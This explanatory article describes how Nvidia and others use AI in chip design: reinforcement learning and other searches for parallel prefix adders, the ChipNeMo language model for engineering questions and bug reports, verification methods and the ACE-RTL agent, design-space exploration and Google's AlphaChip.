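The leftmost digit of the sum can depend on a carry from the rightmost column. The simplest design, the ripple-carry adder, passes the carry one column at a time, so its delay grows in proportion to the number of bits.

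Faster adders work out what each column would do with a carry before they know whether one will arrive. For column *i*, with input bits aᵢ and bᵢ, the circuit computes two signals:

gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ (the column generates a carry by itself)

pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ (the column passes on a carry if it receives one)

In the example, column 0 (the rightmost) generates a carry, columns 1 and 2 pass it on, and column 3 does neither.

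A block of neighbouring columns also has these two signals. To join a left-hand block L to the block R on its right, the circuit computes:

G = G_L OR (P_L AND G_R)

P = P_L AND P_R

The joined block generates a carry if L does, or if R does and L passes it on. Columns 1 and 2 together have G = 0 and P = 1. Joining them to column 0 gives G = 0 OR (1 AND 1) = 1, so a carry leaves column 2. Once the adder has computed every carry, it combines pᵢ with the carry from the column to the right to get each digit of the sum.

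### Two ways to arrange eight bits

Engineers call the small circuit that joins two blocks a node. An 8-bit adder needs the results for seven blocks, each starting at a different column from 1 to 7 and running down to column 0. The order in which nodes join neighbouring blocks doesn't affect the answer, so designers can choose the order. Circuits built this way are called parallel prefix adders.

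The ripple-carry adder joins one column at a time, which takes seven nodes in seven levels. The Sklansky adder, from 1960, works on several blocks at once:

1. The first level joins columns in pairs, making blocks 1–0, 3–2, 5–4 and 7–6.
2. The second level uses block 1–0 to make 2–0 and 3–0, and block 5–4 to make 6–4 and 7–4.
3. The third level joins block 3–0 to column 4 and to blocks 5–4, 6–4 and 7–4, which completes the remaining four results.

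This takes 12 nodes but only three levels. Two other standard designs make different compromises:

| 8-bit adder | Nodes | Levels | Most nodes that any one node feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Brent–Kung | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Sklansky | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Kogge–Stone | 17 | 3 | 2 |

More nodes take more area, and more levels usually take more time. In the Sklansky adder, the node for block 3–0 drives four others, and a heavily loaded gate switches slowly. In a 64-bit version, the most heavily loaded node drives 32. Kogge–Stone avoids this with extra nodes and wiring. The last level of an 8-bit Kogge–Stone adder has four long wires running side by side, each crossing four columns.

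There is a limit to how good these compromises can get. Snir proved that the number of nodes plus the number of levels in an n-bit adder is at least 2n − 2, a bound that *PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses as a target. For eight bits, the minimum is 14. The ripple-carry adder reaches it, while Brent–Kung and Sklansky come to 15.

Counting nodes and levels is only a rough guide to a real circuit. *Fast Prefix Adders for Non-Uniform Input Arrival Times* (Held and Spirkl, 2014) points out that an adder that minimises delay in nodes can be up to twice as slow as necessary when delay is counted in logic gates. Synthesis software then changes the circuit by resizing gates, duplicating them and adding buffers. Inside a multiplier, the adder's inputs also don't all arrive at the same time, so a design that treats every column alike may waste area on columns that don't need to be fast.

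### How PrefixRL changes a design

In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) synthesised every design their agent tried and measured the result. The agent works on a triangular grid, in which square (i, j) represents the block of bits from i down to j. The squares on the diagonal are the adder's inputs and those in the first column are its outputs, so they are always full. The agent can add or remove a node in any other square. A 4-bit adder has only three such squares, but a 64-bit adder has 1,953, which allows about 10⁵⁸⁸ ways to fill the grid, including many that don't work.

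Dally's 2023 slides show the agent adding node (3,2) to a 4-bit adder. If it starts from a ripple-carry adder, the grid changes like this (I is an input, O an output and + the new node):

```
Ripple-carry           After adding (3,2)
     0 1 2 3                0 1 2 3
0    I                 0    I
1    O I               1    O I
2    O . I             2    O . I
3    O . . I           3    O . + I
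```

At first, node (3,0) joins column 3 to block (2,0), which can't be computed until block (1,0) is ready. After node (3,2) is added, (3,0) instead joins (3,2) to (1,0), and both of those are ready after one level. The adder goes from three nodes and three levels to four nodes and two levels, and is now the 4-bit Sklansky adder.

Some changes leave a node without the inputs it needs. A program called a legaliser then inserts the missing nodes, so that every design still adds numbers correctly. For example, if the agent inserts (3,1) into the ripple-carry adder, that node has to join column 3 to block (2,1), which doesn't exist, so the legaliser inserts (2,1) as well. The result has five nodes and still three levels, so it would probably be larger and no faster.

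After each change, a generator turns the grid into gates. The synthesis software then optimises them and reports the area and delay. The reward is the reduction in each since the previous step.

PrefixRL learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action. After an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program moves its estimate towards this target:

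target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the best next action, Q is its estimated value, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. PrefixRL uses a version called double Q-learning, in which one copy of the neural network chooses a′ and another estimates its value. With a single copy, the program would tend to choose actions whose value it had overestimated.

The network takes the grid as input and gives every square two values, one for area and one for delay. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each counts. Nvidia trained separate agents with different weights to get a range of adders, from small and slow to large and fast.

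Synthesis takes most of the computing. Synthesising a 64-bit adder takes about 35 seconds, according to Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Zuo and colleagues report that training takes over 500,000 steps. At that rate, one processor would need more than 200 days to synthesise that many designs. Nvidia spread the work over many processors and let the agent continue without waiting for results, since it needs only the grid to choose its next action. The program also stored each result in case the same design came up again. Training for 64-bit adders still took several weeks, according to Zuo and colleagues. Nvidia reports that it took over 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs for each GPU.

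### What does "20 or 30% better" mean?

The figure most likely refers to area at equal delay. NVIDIA reports that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from an unnamed leading commercial design tool. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* gives this result as an example of what Dally meant. Roy and colleagues also found savings of up to 30.2% over adders from earlier research. Both figures are the best results from a range of designs, so a typical saving would be smaller.

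"Human designs" describes these baselines only loosely. The 25% comparison is with a program-generated adder, although people wrote the program and devised the standard structures that such tools use.

Dally told Dean that PrefixRL searches for an adder that "barely meets timing" and is as small and low in power as possible. A chip's clock ticks at a fixed rate, so an adder that finishes early usually gains nothing. Even so, PrefixRL's 64-bit adders were both faster and smaller than the commercial tool's, according to NVIDIA. A note in Dally's slides, "550ps to 320ps at 51um2", seems to mean that PrefixRL cut the delay by 42% at the same area.

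The evidence on power is indirect. In 2021 Nvidia described PrefixRL as a game in which the smallest area and power consumption earn the high score, but the published system rewards only reductions in area and delay. Nvidia justifies this by saying that power closely follows area in these circuits.

PrefixRL's designs occupy very little of a GPU. Nvidia's Hopper generation, released in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. One 64-bit adder that Nvidia shows covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 were that size, they would cover about 0.4 mm², or 0.05% of the 814 mm² Hopper chip. Without the 25% saving, they would cover another 0.14 mm². A smaller adder in a critical place could still let a designer raise the clock speed or save power, but Nvidia hasn't published the measured effect on a whole GPU.

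Zuo and colleagues measured the effect on a larger block, an array of 256 multiply-and-add units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI chips. They replaced two adders in each unit with better ones from their own program. The array's area fell by 1% to 3%. Its delay fell by 7% to 10% with open-source design software, but by less than 1% with a commercial tool.

### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

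Nvidia researchers have since found a better way to search. *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with PrefixRL, trains a neural network to represent each adder as a list of numbers, so that adders of similar quality have similar lists. A second network predicts an adder's quality from its list. The program adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the predicted quality, turns the new list back into an adder, synthesises it and retrains the networks on the result. A penalty keeps the search close to designs the networks were trained on, because the predictions for other designs are often far too optimistic.

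A comparison on 64-bit adders allowed each method just under 70,000 syntheses. With delay given twice the weight of area, CircuitVAE's best adder measured 572 square micrometres, compared with 650 for PrefixRL's, and was slightly faster. CircuitVAE matched PrefixRL's best adder using about a third of the syntheses PrefixRL had needed to produce it.

A plain genetic algorithm also beat PrefixRL in this test at all three settings of the weight. It found an adder of 598 square micrometres at the same setting. PrefixRL might have caught up with more computing, but the result suggests that much of its original advantage came from measuring real circuits, which any search method can do. CircuitVAE also beat a commercial tool in a more realistic test, designing 31-bit adders for part of a real chip in an 8 nm process.

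Lai, Liu and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, in *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs*. The method records the changes it has tried and returns to the most promising ones. On one consumer GPU and a 16-core processor, the search found adders with up to 26% less delay or 30% less area than PrefixRL's. But each method could run only 1,000 full syntheses, a tiny fraction of what Nvidia used, so this mostly shows that PrefixRL learns slowly. The search also found a 128-bit adder with 10 levels and 244 nodes. The levels and nodes add up to 254, which is Snir's limit, so no 10-level adder of that width can have fewer nodes.

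PrefixRL's results also depend on the adder it starts from. Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGPT*, looked for the smallest 32-bit adder with at most seven levels. PrefixRL got down to 77 nodes when it started from Sklansky and 128 from Kogge–Stone, and it found no valid design from Brent–Kung. Their program, also called PrefixGPT, first learns from a million random adders and then improves by reinforcement learning. It builds each adder from nothing, one node at a time, and can choose only nodes whose inputs already exist, so it doesn't need a legaliser. It needed 57 to 61 nodes, whichever design they gave it as an example. At 48 bits, its best area-delay product was 15.1% lower than PrefixRL's.

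Zuo and colleagues gave the job to a language model with 32 billion parameters. It first arranges only the nodes that compute the final carry, which for 16 bits reduces the number of possible designs from about 10⁴⁸ to 10⁶. Conventional software fills in the other nodes, and the model then repairs whichever path is too slow. They compared it with the other methods on 64-bit adders whose right-hand columns received their inputs first:

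| Method | Area (square micrometres) | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm from 2007 | 1,130 | 1.531 |
| PrefixRL | 1,078 | 1.498 |
| CircuitVAE | 1,074 | 1.508 |
| PrefixGPT | 1,051 | 1.511 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1,045 | 1.512 |
| PrefixAgent | 938 | 1.488 |

PrefixAgent produced one design, while each of the other learning methods tried 5,000. For PrefixRL, 5,000 is again very few, and Zuo and colleagues had to write their own versions of PrefixRL and CircuitVAE. Even so, PrefixRL beat an algorithm from 2007 by less than 5%, which shows how much it relies on large amounts of computation.

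A 25% saving over commercial software may not be typical. In the same paper's tests on a 32 nm process, PrefixAgent's adders were only 3% to 6% smaller than a commercial tool's at almost the same delay. Nvidia used a newer process and may have used a different tool, and commercial tools may also have improved since.

Other groups have turned to diffusion models, which generate designs by gradually removing noise, as image generators do. *AC-Refiner* (2025) presents diffusion as a remedy for the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. *From Generation to Discovery* (2026) reports a 32-bit adder 17% faster and 18% smaller than Kogge–Stone, a 1973 design that is easier to beat than PrefixRL's.

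Redesigning the circuit around the adder may gain more than redesigning the adder itself. In *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, whose internal adders came from a library of standard structures such as Sklansky and Kogge–Stone. Trying different adder and multiplier structures in the original design reduced its smallest area by only 6%. Adding the model's rewriting and further optimisation of the gates brought the reduction to 34%.

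## How does Nvidia use language models for engineering questions, bugs and verification?

NVCell and PrefixRL handle problems where software can score every attempt. Designers spend much of their day on work that is harder to score, such as finding out how an existing block behaves or why a test failed. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) cites internal Nvidia studies in which debugging and checklist tasks took up to 60% of a typical chip designer's time.

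Dally told Dean that Nvidia uses two language models for this work, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo. The company further trained a general model on its own design documents, including the RTL of every GPU it has designed. The 2023 paper, which Dally co-wrote, describes ChipNeMo in detail. Nvidia has revealed much less about BugNeMo, and the paper's experiments on bug reports are the best guide to what it does.

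### Training a model on Nvidia's documents

Liu and colleagues started with two versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They collected 23.1 billion tokens of internal data, where a token is a word or part of one. About half was design code, and the rest included documentation, bug reports and verification code. They then adapted the models in three steps:

1. They added about 9,000 tokens for chip design terms to LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000. This shortened Nvidia's text by only 1.6% to 3.3%.
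2. They continued the original training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, on about 24 billion tokens. They repeated the documentation several times and used only part of the design code. About 9% of the text came from Wikipedia and GitHub, to preserve the model's general abilities.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 128,000 general examples of questions and answers, plus 1,152 that Nvidia's experts had written about chip design.

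The second step needs care because a model can lose old knowledge as it learns new material. Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about chips. Its average score was 49.8% after training with small updates, but only 25.5% when the updates were 60 times larger. The original LLaMA 2 scored 43.4%.

Adapting the larger model took about 5,100 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of what Meta used to train it. Running it in-house also meant Nvidia didn't have to send confidential designs to another company.

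### Looking up the answer

A language model can give a fluent but false answer, so the chatbot searches Nvidia's documents before it replies, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. For their test, Liu and colleagues split 1,800 documents into 67,000 passages of about 512 characters each. A small retrieval model picks the eight passages that seem most relevant to the question, and ChipNeMo receives them with the question.

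Liu and colleagues also trained the retrieval model. They had a language model write questions about randomly chosen passages, then searched for other passages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. Training on 3,000 such examples doubled the retrieval model's accuracy.

Some questions are still hard to answer by looking up a passage. One engineer asked what a certain buffer was for, and a passage fully explained that it puts responses from memory back into the order of the requests. Another question was which "DL" handles build problems. The right passage named a support group, but a reader had to know that DL meant a mailing list and that this group was one. Liu and colleagues write that engineers' real questions are more often of this harder kind.

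Human evaluators scored answers to 88 questions out of 10. These averages follow from the scores and differences in the paper:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| ChipNeMo, 13 billion parameters | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 2.4 | 7.4 |

Looking up documents helped the 13-billion-parameter model more than the extra training did. With both, it matched a general model that is five times its size and costs much more to run.

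The second use was writing short programs, or scripts, to control design software. ChipNeMo got more than half of these right. It couldn't do some of the hardest tasks until people added explanations of the functions it needed.

In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues also adapted the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. That model solved 77% of the easy tasks for an internal Nvidia library within five attempts when it could look up documentation. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved none, presumably because it had never seen the library. But on hard tasks for the same library, looking up documentation lowered the adapted model's score from 3.6 to 2.3 out of 10.

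### From a bug report to an engineer

The third use was summarising entries in NVBugs, the database where Nvidia's staff record bugs, requests and other tasks. In one example from the paper, with names disguised, an engineer asked for measurements of how much current certain parts of a finished chip draw, to compare with estimates made before manufacture. The engineer wanted measurements for five levels of activity at two voltages, and wrote that separate figures for each of the six modules "will help".

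In the first of three comments that follow, User A asks whether the request is only for the current chip. User B replies that future chips will probably need the measurements too. User A then says the request is unclear and asks User B for a list of specific needs, with dates and priorities.

ChipNeMo turns this into a technical summary of the measurements, a managerial summary of the exchange between the two users, and a recommendation that assigns the task to User B. The assignment makes sense because User A is waiting for User B's list. The technical summary contains a small mistake, though. It lists separate figures for each module as a requirement, when they would only be helpful. Anyone relying on the summary might plan 60 measurements when 10 would be enough.

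Many entries are too long for the model to read at once. The software shortens file paths, splits the text into chunks and has the model summarise each chunk. It then combines the summaries and repeats the process until everything fits.

People rated ChipNeMo's output on 40 long or complicated bug reports between 4 and 5 out of 7. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes the adapted models as matching or beating a general model five times their size on a range of tasks, but bug reports were an exception. The unadapted 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 did better on both of the summaries and on the assignment. In the later version of the paper, GPT-4 scored 6.0 to 6.3, and the adapted 70-billion-parameter models scored 4.3 to 5.5. Most of what a summary needs is already in the bug report, so knowing Nvidia's designs helps less here than in writing scripts for an internal library.

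### What do junior designers gain?

Dally says the main benefit of ChipNeMo is that junior designers can ask it how a GPU works instead of interrupting a senior engineer. Tom's Hardware reported that he called it "a very patient mentor". His claim is plausible because Nvidia's experts are spread around the world and a designer may have to wait for a reply.

If the 60% figure applied to everyone who works on a GPU, cutting that time by a tenth would save 180 of the 3,000 person-years that a new design takes, or 27 times the labour of porting a cell library by hand.

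But Dally gave no figures for the time saved, and Liu and colleagues scored the chatbot's answers without testing whether engineers who had it finished their work sooner. They also didn't measure how often junior designers, who are the least able to spot a wrong answer, would believe one. They acknowledge a considerable gap between ChipNeMo and human experts in all three uses. Today's general models are much stronger than LLaMA 2, so the 2023 scores probably understate what such an assistant can do now.

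### Why verification is the "long pole"

Verification is the longest stage of chip design, so finishing the other stages faster doesn't necessarily bring the chip out sooner. Verification takes so long because nobody can test everything a chip might do.

Even an adder has too many possible inputs to test completely. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. Unlike an adder, most circuits have memory, so their response also depends on what their flip-flops are storing. Every additional flip-flop doubles the number of possible states. A block with 300 flip-flops has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of them can never occur, but working out which ones is hard.

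Engineers therefore combine several methods. To see what each can do, consider an invented circuit that shares one memory port between two blocks, A and B. A stored bit records whose turn it is if both ask at once:

```
grant A = request A AND (turn is A OR no request from B)
grant B = request B AND (turn is B OR no request from A)
```

If an engineer forgets the part in brackets on the second line, B gets the port whenever it sends a request. If both blocks send requests during A's turn, both get the port and their data collide.

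**Simulation** runs the RTL as a program, one clock cycle at a time. A second program, the testbench, supplies the requests and checks the grants. Testbenches usually generate many of their inputs at random. If A and B each send a request about once in a thousand cycles, both send one in the same cycle about once in a million. A simulator that runs 1,000 cycles per second would take about 17 minutes to reach such a case. It would take over 11 days to reach a bug that requires three such events in the same cycle.

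**Emulation** loads the design into special hardware that behaves like the future chip. If the emulator runs a million cycles per second, those 11 days become 17 minutes. Engineers can also run real software on the design. However, the hardware is expensive, and it is harder to see what is happening inside the circuit. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia still has to emulate its designs because AI can't yet take over all of verification.

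**Coverage** is a record of what the tests have reached. If A and B only make requests in different cycles, the tests can run both lines of the arbiter and achieve full line coverage but still miss the bug. Engineers can add "A and B make requests in the same cycle" to the list of situations to cover, but only if someone thinks of it. Even when the tests reach a situation, the testbench may not check the result.

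**Formal verification** proves that a property always holds. The correct arbiter can never give two grants at once. Two grants would require two requests, and the first line would then require it to be A's turn while the second required it to be B's. This argument covers every possible sequence of requests. For the faulty version, a formal tool would produce a counterexample in which both blocks send requests during A's turn. The tool can run out of time or memory on larger circuits, so engineers often prove properties of one block at a time, or only for a limited number of cycles.

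Nvidia's verification work involves thousands of engineers, millions of tests and billions of compute hours a year, according to the EDA company Cadence, quoted in Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*. If a compute hour means one processor core running for an hour, 2 billion of them would keep about 228,000 cores busy all year. If each core simulated 1,000 cycles per second, together they would simulate only as many cycles in that year as a real 2 GHz chip completes in six weeks.

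### Where AI can help

A language model can write tests for situations that existing tests miss. The simulator shows whether each new test reaches its target, so a failed attempt does little harm. Models can also turn sentences in a specification into assertions, which are rules that the simulator or formal tool checks automatically. *FIXME* (2025), a benchmark for AI-assisted verification, lists early research tools for such work, including LLM4DV, AssertLLM and AutoBench. It describes verification benchmarks as "in their infancy" because most research had focused on writing RTL.

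Language models could also help with triage, the sorting of test failures. A night of testing can produce thousands of failures, many with the same cause, and somebody has to group them and send each group to the right engineer. Liu and colleagues surveyed Nvidia's design teams in 2023 and identified triage as one of four kinds of application for language models, but they left it for later research.

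After triage, an engineer has to find the cause. A wrong output may come from a mistake made thousands of cycles earlier in another block. An AI agent can read the log, suggest a cause, change the code and run the test again.

In formal verification, a model can suggest intermediate facts that make a difficult proof easier. This is one of the safer uses if the verification tool proves each fact before using it. Cadence's formal tool, Jasper, already uses machine learning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

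### An agent that writes and repairs RTL

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-RTL*, describe Nvidia's most detailed published example of such an agent. It has three parts:

1. The Generator writes the RTL. It is a 32-billion-parameter model that Nvidia fine-tuned on 1.7 million examples of writing, extending and repairing hardware code.
2. After each failed simulation, the Reflector compares the expected and actual signals and suggests a fix. This part uses Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.
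3. The Coordinator keeps a history of the errors and attempted fixes, which it passes to the Generator. If the same failure persists for several rounds, it discards the code and has the Generator start again.

Restarting helped with a circuit that detects irregularities in a clock signal. The Generator kept writing versions that checked for irregularities before measuring a normal interval for comparison. After two restarts, it added a bit that records whether the first measurement is complete, and the design passed.

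The agent runs five copies of this process at once and stops when one succeeds. This cut the average number of rounds from 11.3 to 4.1, while the number of tokens rose by only 12%. The copies use fewer tokens per round because they finish before their histories grow long.

Deng and colleagues made the training examples from 157,000 files of public hardware code, selected from about 5 million. Language models wrote specifications for these designs and made versions with faults, such as off-by-one counters, for the Generator to repair. Another language model judged whether each specification matched its code. People checked a sample of its judgements and adjusted its instructions until the scores seemed reasonable.

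### How well do current models do?

Deng and colleagues tested the agent on CVDP, a benchmark that Nvidia introduced in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025). Human experts wrote its 783 problems, which cover 13 kinds of design and verification task. In mid-2025, the best models solved no more than 34% of the code generation problems on the first try and were particularly weak at writing testbenches.

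| Task | Problems | Claude 4 Sonnet, five tries | MAGE, an earlier agent using Claude | ACE-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 94 | 39.4% | 44.7% | 80.9% |
| Writing code from a specification | 78 | 51.3% | 53.9% | 96.2% |
| Modifying code | 55 | 49.1% | 50.9% | 90.9% |
| Debugging code | 35 | 54.3% | 60.0% | 91.4% |

The comparison with Claude is unequal because Claude had to solve each problem without feedback, while ACE-RTL could run the benchmark's own tests for up to 30 rounds and see what had failed. The gap between ACE-RTL and MAGE is better evidence for the method, because MAGE had access to the same tests. But MAGE was also at a disadvantage, because it had to translate the tests into another language and sometimes made mistakes.

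These scores measure how well the agent satisfies tests that someone else has written. An engineer designing a new block has no finished set of correct tests. Deng and colleagues left writing the testbenches for future work.

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), published a month after the first version of ACE-RTL, still describes leading models' scores on CVDP as relatively low. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced, without giving a score, that its Nemotron 3 Ultra led all open models on the benchmark's RTL coding tasks when used with the ACE-RTL agent.

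Results depend heavily on the benchmark. ACE-RTL and MAGE both solve 95.5% of a revised version of VerilogEval, an older set of mostly small problems. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 43.5% of the human-written problems in the original version. By mid-October 2026, Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents had released a much harder test. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. ChipAgents sells chip design agents and made the test difficult on purpose, but the score suggests that success on CVDP doesn't carry over to harder engineering work.

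### Nvidia's agents for chip engineering

Nvidia made the Nemotron announcement on 26 July 2026, at the start of the Design Automation Conference in Long Beach. It also expanded its Agent Toolkit, software for building AI agents that can run engineering programs. The additions include libraries that let an agent solve large systems of equations or simulate physical effects such as heat.

Most of the verification agents come from companies other than Nvidia. Synopsys is building agents that can work unsupervised for long periods, Siemens has several for its Questa One verification software, and ChipAgents is fine-tuning Nemotron models for debugging, formal verification and coverage.

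The clearest measurement in the announcement is of processors rather than AI. Nvidia ran Synopsys's simulator VCS and Cadence's formal verification tool Jasper on its new Vera CPU. Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's computational engineering business, said they performed 1.5 times as well as on AMD's Epyc processors (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). At that rate, a simulation that took 30 hours would take 20. Nvidia uses CPUs rather than its GPUs for this work because simulation and formal verification depend on fast individual processor cores.

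Siemens reports that its agents make library characterisation more than ten times faster, at less than a tenth of the previous token cost. This could help with porting, because NVCell doesn't characterise the cells it lays out. But in its announcement, Siemens doesn't describe the test or say whether Nvidia uses these agents on its own libraries.

On 1 December 2026, Synopsys said that a Nemotron model with additional training had an 11% better pass rate on verification coverage tasks than a leading general model and used tokens 11 times as efficiently. The tasks used UVM, a standard framework for testbenches. The company didn't identify the general model, according to EconoTimes' *Synopsys Says Nemotron Model Delivered 11X Token Efficiency in Chip Verification*, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison.

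### When the test is wrong

The main danger of using AI here is that a wrong test or specification can let a faulty design through. The logic of a finished chip is harder to fix than a program, and a serious mistake may require another tape-out.

An example from the ChipNeMo paper shows how easily this could happen. An engineer asks for an assertion that signal A is true within five cycles of signal B. According to the model's explanation, its assertion applies when B is true and A is false, and requires A to become true within the next five cycles. Suppose B is a request and A is the reply. If a fault leaves A permanently true, the assertion never applies, so it never fails. Whether the model made a mistake depends on what the engineer meant, which the request doesn't make clear.

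The memory port has a similar problem. A broken circuit that never grants anything would satisfy the rule "Never grant both blocks at once", so the specification also needs a rule that every request eventually succeeds.

The risk grows if one model writes both the design and the tests. Suppose a sentence in the specification has two possible readings, and an engineer or a model picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Two engineers working independently would both misread it only 1% of the time. If the model reads it the same way both times, the design and the test would agree on the wrong behaviour 10% of the time.

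Feedback from tests can also lead an agent to repeat a test's mistakes. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, ACE-RTL got stuck on the last test of a decoder. It compared the decoder's wrong outputs with the specification and inferred that the data needed an extra alignment step, which wasn't clear from the specification. The new design passed. This was good debugging because the test was right, but an agent could make the same kind of change to satisfy a wrong test. Deng and colleagues found that mismatches between tests and intended behaviour caused some of the agent's remaining failures. They didn't give it detailed signal recordings, partly because it might then fit the tests at the expense of the specification.

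One strict check is to prove that the new design behaves identically to a trusted one. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* describes VeriThoughts, a benchmark that grades models this way. Because the proof covers every input, it is very useful when an agent rewrites an existing block to make it smaller or faster, but a completely new block has no trusted version to compare with.

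Siemens and Nvidia have agents repeatedly check their own decisions against conventional design software, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026). Costa likewise says AI should make engineers use physics and design rule checks more often, not replace those checks. Such software can reliably find a timing error or a misplaced wire, but it can't check whether the specification describes what the customer wanted.

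Engineers can check a testbench by planting bugs in a working design. If the testbench still passes a version with an off-by-one counter, it isn't checking enough. Language models could supply many such bugs, as they did for ACE-RTL's training data. In the memory port example, a planted bug that blocks every grant would reveal that the second rule is missing.

It also helps to have different people, or at least different models, write the design and the tests. Two models trained on similar data may still misread the specification in the same way, so an engineer who knows what the block is for should review the assertions. Running real software on an emulator provides another check, because the people who wrote the software had their own understanding of what the chip should do.

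## How does AI search among floorplans and architectures?

Before engineers write the RTL for a chip, they choose the size of its memories, the number of its arithmetic units and much else. Later they decide where to place the large blocks. Engineers call the search for a good combination of these choices design-space exploration. *gem5 Co-Pilot* (2025) defines it as finding the best parameters for a goal under given constraints. One of its examples is choosing a processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) to run a program as fast as possible within a power limit.

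Trying every combination is rarely possible. Suppose a design has eight settings with ten options each, and simulating one version takes an hour. Simulating all 100 million combinations would take 1,000 computers more than 11 years. Testing the options for one setting at a time would take only 80 simulations, but it could miss good combinations because the settings affect each other. For example, a larger cache might be useless until the chip also has more arithmetic units.

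A neural network that predicts simulation results can make the search much shorter. The team simulates 200 random combinations and trains the network on the results. The network can then rate all 100 million combinations quickly. The team simulates the 50 with the best predicted results, adds the new data to the training set and repeats the process. After ten rounds it has run 700 simulations, which would take 50 computers 14 hours.

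The predictor may be wrong about designs unlike any in its training data, so the search can miss good ones. Bayesian optimisation deals with this by also estimating how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose the best design so far runs a program in 9.9 milliseconds. The predictor gives 10.0 for design X, with a standard error of 0.1, and 10.3 for design Y, with a standard error of 1.0. If the errors follow a normal distribution, X has a 16% chance of beating 9.9 and Y has a 34% chance. Y could also beat it by much more, so the search would probably simulate Y next, even though X has the better prediction.

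Most searches also have more than one goal. Here are four invented cache designs:

| Design | Run time (milliseconds) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 2.5 |
| C | 11 | 3.0 |
| D | 9 | 4.0 |

C is slower than B and uses more power, so there is no reason to choose it. A, B and D form the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on one goal without being worse on another. Software can find the front, but people have to decide how much power an extra millisecond is worth. With a limit of 3 watts, they would choose B. Nvidia trained PrefixRL agents with different weights for area and delay to find a front of this kind among adders.

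### How AlphaChip places large blocks

Besides millions of standard cells, a chip contains macros, large ready-made blocks that are often memories. A poor arrangement of macros makes wires long or leaves too little room for wiring. Even ten different macros on a grid of 100 squares can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways, and judging an arrangement accurately requires placing and routing everything else around it.

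Computer Weekly reported that Dean, in the conversation with Dally, cited Google's AlphaChip as a success for AI in this work. Google reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that the program could produce floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat human ones in power, performance and area.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, describe how it works:

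1. The program divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. In Google's 7 nm version of Ariane, an open processor design, 83,000 cells become 799 clusters.
2. The agent places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. Ariane has 133.
3. Another program positions the clusters, treating the connections between blocks as forces.
4. The program calculates a proxy cost, a quick estimate of how good the finished layout will be.
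5. The agent receives the negative of the proxy cost as its reward, and starts again.

With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, the cost is:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Each term is a unitless score. One AlphaChip layout of Ariane scored 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion. These scores gave it a proxy cost of 0.761 and a reward of −0.761.

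The agent gets this number only after placing all 133 macros, so it is hard to tell which placements were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn. Google tries to remedy this by pre-training the agent on other blocks before it starts on the new one. For the *Nature* paper, Google pre-trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report that a pre-trained agent took six hours to produce a layout for Ariane that an agent without pre-training came close to matching after 48 hours.

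### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it to design its own chips. According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips, which taped out in 2020. It laid out 15 blocks of the v5p in 2021 and 25 of Trillium in 2022, and Google later used seven of its layouts in the Axion CPU. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* quotes the chip company MediaTek, which has extended the method and combined it with other industry techniques.

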